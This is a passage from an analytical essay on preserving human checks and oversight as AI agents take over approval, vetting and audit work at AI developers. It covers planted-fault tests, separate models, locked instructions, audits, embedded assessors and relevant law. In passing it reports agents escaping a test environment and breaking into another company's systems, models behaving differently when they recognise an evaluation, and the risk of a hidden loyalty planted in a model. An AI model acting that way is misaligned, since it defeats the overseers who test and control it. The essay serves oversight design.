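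It is also unclear how well the people who read those 50 transcripts judge them. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the human review step or the AI summaries used in it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Both companies acknowledge that automated monitoring also has gaps.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person diverts much of the criticism from the system's design and the company behind it.

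In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Although the driver was clearly at fault, Uber had recently cut its crews from two people to one, leaving a single employee to stay alert for hours while almost nothing went wrong.

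A lawyer who approves 80 agent-prepared contracts a day could end up in a similar position. If one of those contracts lets a supplier keep customer data, the record will show that the lawyer approved it, but probably not that a manager set the quota at 80 or that the agent's summary omitted the clause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a stricter test for responsibility, which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The lawyer's name on the contract doesn't establish that the lawyer did either.

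Williams finds a comparable misallocation in New York's court rules and guidelines on AI. They require lawyers, and in some courts people representing themselves, to understand the limits of their tools and review the output carefully, although there is little evidence on how often those tools fail at particular legal tasks. A support department could do the same by telling its staff to "verify all AI output" without giving them error rates or extra time.

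The opposite failure is a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is clearly answerable for what an agent did. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning about such gaps in scientific research. Requiring a named approver makes someone formally answerable, which may make that person more careful, but only if they have time to review the decision properly. Without that time, the approver can be blamed for the decision but does not improve it.

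### Experts who see only the hard cases

Defenders of triage reply that experts waste much of their time on routine cases, and that handing those to an agent lets the experts concentrate on the hard ones. A lawyer who no longer reads 30 standard non-disclosure agreements can spend the afternoon on one unusual licence.

Evidence from medicine partly supports them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and misjudged how much they overlapped with their own information. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later trials in which doctors working with an AI model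 did not reliably outperform the model alone. If the same holds for contracts, a lawyer who glances at every recommendation may add less than one who properly decides a tenth of the cases and leaves the rest to the agent.

An internal check has to resist manipulation and pressure as well as be accurate. Radiology differs in this respect, because patients don't try to persuade the AI to overlook a tumour and radiologists don't have to resist managers who want it overlooked. Triage also works only if the agent can tell which cases are hard. A contract with a familiar supplier may look routine because the document leaves out an important fact, such as a change in the supplier's ownership.

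The experts who approve decisions also have to maintain their skills. A lawyer usually learns to recognise a strange clause by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and a company that gives all the ordinary contracts to an agent removes that training. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats such loss of skill as a gradual, long-term risk.

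A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that people may lose skills soon after they start relying on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted the technology and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the decline. Polyp detection also relies on quick visual attention, which may fade faster than a lawyer's knowledge of contracts. New lawyers are a greater concern, because they may never acquire that knowledge if they start by approving an AI agent's work.

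## Ways to keep independent checks in an automated company

Companies that automate support work can try to rebuild the checks they lose. If they can do this well enough, the fourth premise, that nothing else compensates for the lost checks, is false. A remedy can help block a bad action, detect it or get it reported, but most do only one of these. Few have a track record at AI developers, so much of the evidence comes from other industries.

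### Decisions reserved for people

A company can commit to a list of non-delegable decisions that only humans may make, so that people keep the power to block them. For research, Pistillo and colleagues give the examples of approving an expensive training run, the deployment of a model or any weakening of the oversight of AI agents, all of which could have severe or irreversible effects.

The last example matters most for support functions, because rewriting a compliance agent's instructions can weaken oversight even if nobody describes the change that way. A list for these departments might also include the first grant of access to a set of weights, any exception to a vetting rule, and the closing of a complaint about a manager. Such decisions are probably rare. A company that makes 50 a month and spends two hours on each needs 100 hours of staff time a month, which is less than one full-time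 job.

Under US arms-export rules, only an "empowered official" may sign a company's application for an export licence. This official must be an employee with management authority who can look into any aspect of the proposed export and refuse to sign without being penalized. The rules cover weapons and related technical data, not AI models in general, but a developer could use the same wording to define the role of whoever approves access to model weights.

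A list of decisions that need human review fails if people can describe a decision in a way that keeps it off the list. For example, a research lead who wants to give a contractor a copy of the model weights might call it a "storage migration". A list that covers only releases also misses earlier decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release may come after hundreds of such decisions. But if the company lists them all, its reviewers will have so many decisions to make that they start approving whatever the agent recommends.

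### Planted faults

A company can test its checks by sending through a request it knows is bad. These tests improve detection and can expose a broken check before a real offender finds it.

Airport security has long tested its screeners in two ways. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Covert testers try to carry fake weapons through the whole checkpoint. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

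A test of the alarm alone would have counted that as a success. Automated approval chains need end-to-end testing for the same reason. Suppose the agent flags 90% of bad requests, the human reviewer rejects 80% of those, and 95% of the rejections stand after a vice-president calls to object. Each step performs fairly well on its own, but the whole chain stops only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, of bad requests.

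Passing a few tests proves little. If a chain misses a share *m* of bad requests, then

P(it catches all *n* planted faults) = (1 − m)ⁿ

A chain that misses one bad request in a hundred has a 74% chance of passing all of 30 tests, but a chain that misses one in ten still has a 4% chance. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the company would need the chain to pass about 300 tests without a miss.

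Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert, because people get worse at spotting things they rarely see. In the earlier example of 10,000 monthly requests, the agent flags 209 for staff to read, and nine of those are bad. If the company plants 30 more bad requests and the agent flags 27 of them, the share of flagged requests that are bad rises from about 4% to 15%.

The tests take staff time and use up some goodwill. They also need to end safely, so a fictional contractor who passes every check should receive a decoy file, not the weights. Pistillo and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so an agent might be stricter with a test that looks too tidy than with a real request. Basing the tests on past requests would make them harder to recognise.

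Testing also repairs nothing by itself. Covert testers reportedly still got through US checkpoints more than 70% of the time in 2017.

### A different model, a separate team and locked instructions

Running the approving agent on another developer's model should improve detection, but perhaps only modestly, since Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from three companies often made the same errors. A weaker model that makes different mistakes may be more useful than a strong one that makes the same mistakes. For two reviewers who miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of faults, with correlation ρ between their misses,

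P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the company's own model misses 10% of faults. If a second copy also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.8, then 8.2% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer is instead a weaker model that misses 15%, but the correlation is only 0.3, then 4.7% get past both. These correlations are made up, but a company could measure its own by giving both agents the same planted faults and counting how many get past both.

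If either agent can refuse a request, more good requests will be refused. If each agent wrongly refuses 2% of them, up to 400 in every 10,000 will need a second review. Using a rival's model also means letting the rival's systems process confidential contracts, unless the developer downloads a publicly available (open-weight) model and runs it on its own machines.

Having a separate team run the approving agent protects the agent's power to block requests. If the legal department owns the agent, the research lead can't quietly lower its approval threshold. The settlement clerks at Barings had no such protection. The legal department would need its own engineers, and it would still depend on the research side for new versions of the model. A new version can behave differently under the same instructions, so the department should be able to test each update with planted faults and keep the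 old version if the new one does worse.

The company can also prevent any executive from changing certain instructions alone. For example, the software could run the agent only if the general counsel and the head of internal audit have both signed its current instructions. This also protects the power to block, but it slows down urgent repairs, such as closing a loophole that someone discovers outside working hours. The company could avoid most of that delay by letting either signatory tighten a rule immediately and requiring both signatures only to loosen one.

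An executive could get around the lock by changing the documents the agent reads, such as the list of approved suppliers, or by sending the request to a different agent. The lock would have to cover those documents, and the permission system would have to accept approvals only from the locked agent. Two signatories who owe their jobs to the chief executive also offer little protection against the chief executive.

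### Warnings that reach several people

An agent can send its objections to several people at once, such as the head of compliance, the head of internal audit and a committee of the board, so that no single executive can suppress them. Many companies have a similar arrangement for their chief auditor, who reports to the board's audit committee on substance and to the chief executive on administrative matters.

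The main drawback is that warnings take up the recipients' attention. If an agent escalated one in a thousand of the 10,000 monthly requests, a committee that meets once a quarter would have 30 warnings to review at each meeting. The committee could ask to see only objections that a manager has overruled and attempts to change the agent's instructions, and leave the rest to the compliance department.

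Sending a warning to more people doesn't guarantee that any of them will act, because each may assume that another is dealing with it, like the students who heard the seizure. It would help to give one recipient a deadline for a written answer and let the others see whether that person meets it. The agent must also be able to leave out anyone the warning accuses, and no research team should be able to edit the agent's list of recipients.

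### Internal audit

Internal audit can detect failures in all these arrangements and report them to the board, although it doesn't block individual requests. Gomez and colleagues describe how it could work at an AI developer, with a chief audit executive proposing an audit plan for the board to approve. The plan would be organized around the company's largest risks instead of covering each department in turn.

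Audits can examine the model itself, the systems around it or the company's governance. Model audits are the most expensive and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

The checks that support staff perform mostly fall under the system and governance levels, where auditors with ordinary IT or compliance experience can do much of the work. Automation reduces this advantage because once an AI agent grants access, an audit of access control is partly an audit of a model. Such an audit will probably cost more and go out of date sooner.

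An auditor might pick 40 access grants at random. For each one, the auditor would find the original request, the agent's stated reasons, the version of its instructions in force that day, and the person who approved the grant. The auditor would then ask the project's engineers whether the description in the request was true. The auditor could not check this from the logs alone, because an agent can accurately log a false statement.

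Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days. If a company upgrades its approving agent with each release, an annual audit would miss about two in three versions. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better but take more of the audited staff's time.

A company also has to choose between using its own employees as auditors and hiring an outside firm. Employees create less risk of leaks but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. The most sensitive material could stay in a "clean room", a controlled space where auditors can examine it but not take it away. Gomez and colleagues also cite a concern that auditors may struggle to stay independent at fast-moving, founder-led companies.

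Using AI can also make auditors less independent, even if they report directly to the board. Suppose Anthropic's auditors used Claude to search through requests that Claude had approved. They might miss what the approving agent missed, because their evidence came from the same model. If the research side had planted a hidden loyalty in the model, the copy used for the audit could have it too.

Auditors can use the company's model and stay reasonably independent if they don't rely on it alone. They could check part of the sample with another developer's model, check part with ordinary software that compares dates and account numbers, and read some cases themselves before seeing any AI verdict. They should control the instructions of any agent they use, and test their own process too by planting faults in it. If the company denied them time for this, the internal audit department would lose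 much of its independence.

### Outside assessors with an employee's access

Outsiders can examine a company without depending on it for promotion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to what its own employees have. The evaluators would normally work in the company's offices, much as inspectors already do at nuclear plants, banks and food producers.

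The first two trials took place in 2026. In March, an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

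The OpenAI investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Even outsiders can end up relying on AI to check AI, although they have a different stake in the result.

Embedded assessors can detect and report problems, but they generally can't stop anything. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and if that failed, to a government agency.

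Assessors may see the developer's trade secrets or discover misconduct that leads to a lawsuit. The developer can reduce the first risk by vetting assessors, limiting what they can take away and agreeing a waiting period before they work for a rival. Negotiating contracts and answering assessors' questions also takes up staff time.

The assessors might never examine the support departments. Charnock and colleagues focus on agent monitoring, agent permissions and model alignment. An assessor who studied permissions would examine an agent that grants access to weights, but might not ask who vets contractors or who can edit the instructions of the agent that handles complaints. A developer could easily widen the assignment to include these systems, since they are less secret than a new training method.

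The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a promise to do this on its own, while its other proposals for slowing down AI development depend on the rest of the industry. A promise to admit assessors is easier to verify than most safety promises, because the assessors will know if the company breaks it.

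### Recording who could have stopped a decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record of each consequential decision. It would name the decision-maker, the people who provided the evidence, anyone who objected in advance and anyone who overrode a warning. It would also include the objections, whether anyone could still halt or reverse the decision, and how things turned out. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

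The record mainly supports reporting, although a person who has to sign an override may hesitate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, adds that the reasons for an override should be recorded before a release, so that a chief executive can't release first and explain later.

Nobody could write such a record by hand for 10,000 routine requests. But Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named person to answer for the standing instructions that agents carry out. In the earlier example, whoever signed the agent's instructions would answer for all 9,791 requests it cleared. That person would have good reason to ask how often the agent makes mistakes. But the arrangement would become another moral crumple zone if they lacked the authority to change the instructions or the time to test them.

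Records can also fail as a check. Staff may add objections after a decision is made, so the record shows dissent that could not have changed it. If a damning record has no consequences, people will stop taking records seriously. Judging decisions by their outcomes also causes problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to judging a surgeon by death rate, which the surgeon can keep low by refusing the sickest patients. They suggest judging whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic.

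They treat the power to stop something as unproven until someone has used or tested it. A support department could test this power by switching off its access agent for a day to see whether staff can still grant and revoke permissions by hand. They also think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. A buyer's most useful work often changes a decision, for example when the research lead agrees to a narrower contract.

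### What the law requires

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on internal control apply to listed companies. These already included Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports.

The law requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify each quarterly and annual report personally. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls over financial reporting that managers assess each year. Newly listed companies get a grace period until their second annual report. Anthropic's should end in early 2028, unless the SEC changes its rules. New companies normally start as "non-accelerated filers", which don't need an auditor's opinion on controls, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)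 lists the company as one. Anthropic is large enough that it should leave that category by the end of 2027.

These rules cover an agent that matches invoices, because its mistakes can distort the accounts, but they mostly don't cover one that decides who may copy model weights. A 1977 law comes closer to covering the second agent, since it requires listed companies to have accounting controls that allow access to assets only with management's "general or specific authorization". But in 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the SEC's attempt to apply that provision to weak cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds. Even if the provision did apply, standing instructions to an agent might count as general authorisation.

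These laws mostly require people in top positions. Chief executives and finance chiefs must sign the certifications, and Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors to be human. Neither rule protects the job of a buyer or an access administrator. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not.

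The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on assurance, suggesting that developers assign it to someone such as a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent. It also requires qualified independent evaluators to take part in testing models, according to Charnock and colleagues, but testing a model doesn't reveal who approved a contractor. The code expects background checks on people who could obtain unreleased model weights, but it doesn't require a human to carry them out. Developers choose whether to sign the code, and Meta declined.

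California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and how their internal governance ensures that they follow their own safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Both laws let a developer use AI agents for the checks if it describes its practices truthfully and follows them. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit of compliance with its rules on safety frameworks, as Charnock and colleagues note. If a developer's framework promised that a person would approve every transfer of weights, outside auditors could check whether the developer had kept that promise.

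The clearest requirements for human involvement concern HR. European data protection law generally gives people the right not to face significant decisions made solely by a machine, and the right to have a person review any such decisions the law allows. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, cover hiring, promotion and dismissal. A reviewer counts as human involvement under these rules only if they understand the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company that lacks such a reviewer must tell the people affected and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

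These HR rules protect people from unfair rejection, but an internal check more often has to catch an unjustified approval. A contractor whom an agent wrongly clears has no reason to demand that a person review the decision, as one it wrongly rejects might. Still, California's definition would be a good standard for any approval that a company describes as human.

### Who could back a refusal at Anthropic

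Anthropic's filings show in unusual detail who has authority over its internal checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. The basic structure hasn't changed since Anthropic first filed in October.

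The founders' share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the time of the October filing, the trust had filled four of its five seats. The trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

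Anthropic also has a board committee for safety and risk, but Sharma reports that under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessments and the resulting release plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a release if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks. A compliance officer who objects to any other release would therefore need a way to take the objection to someone other than the two officials who decide. Ordinary shareholders can do little to help, because outside investors must hold at least 10% of a defined group of votes for a year before they can sue to enforce the trust agreement.

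The money at stake makes refusals harder. Anthropic has about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which bills would continue and what would happen to executives' pay. A company that has already worked out how to afford a delay can more easily give a lawyer another week.
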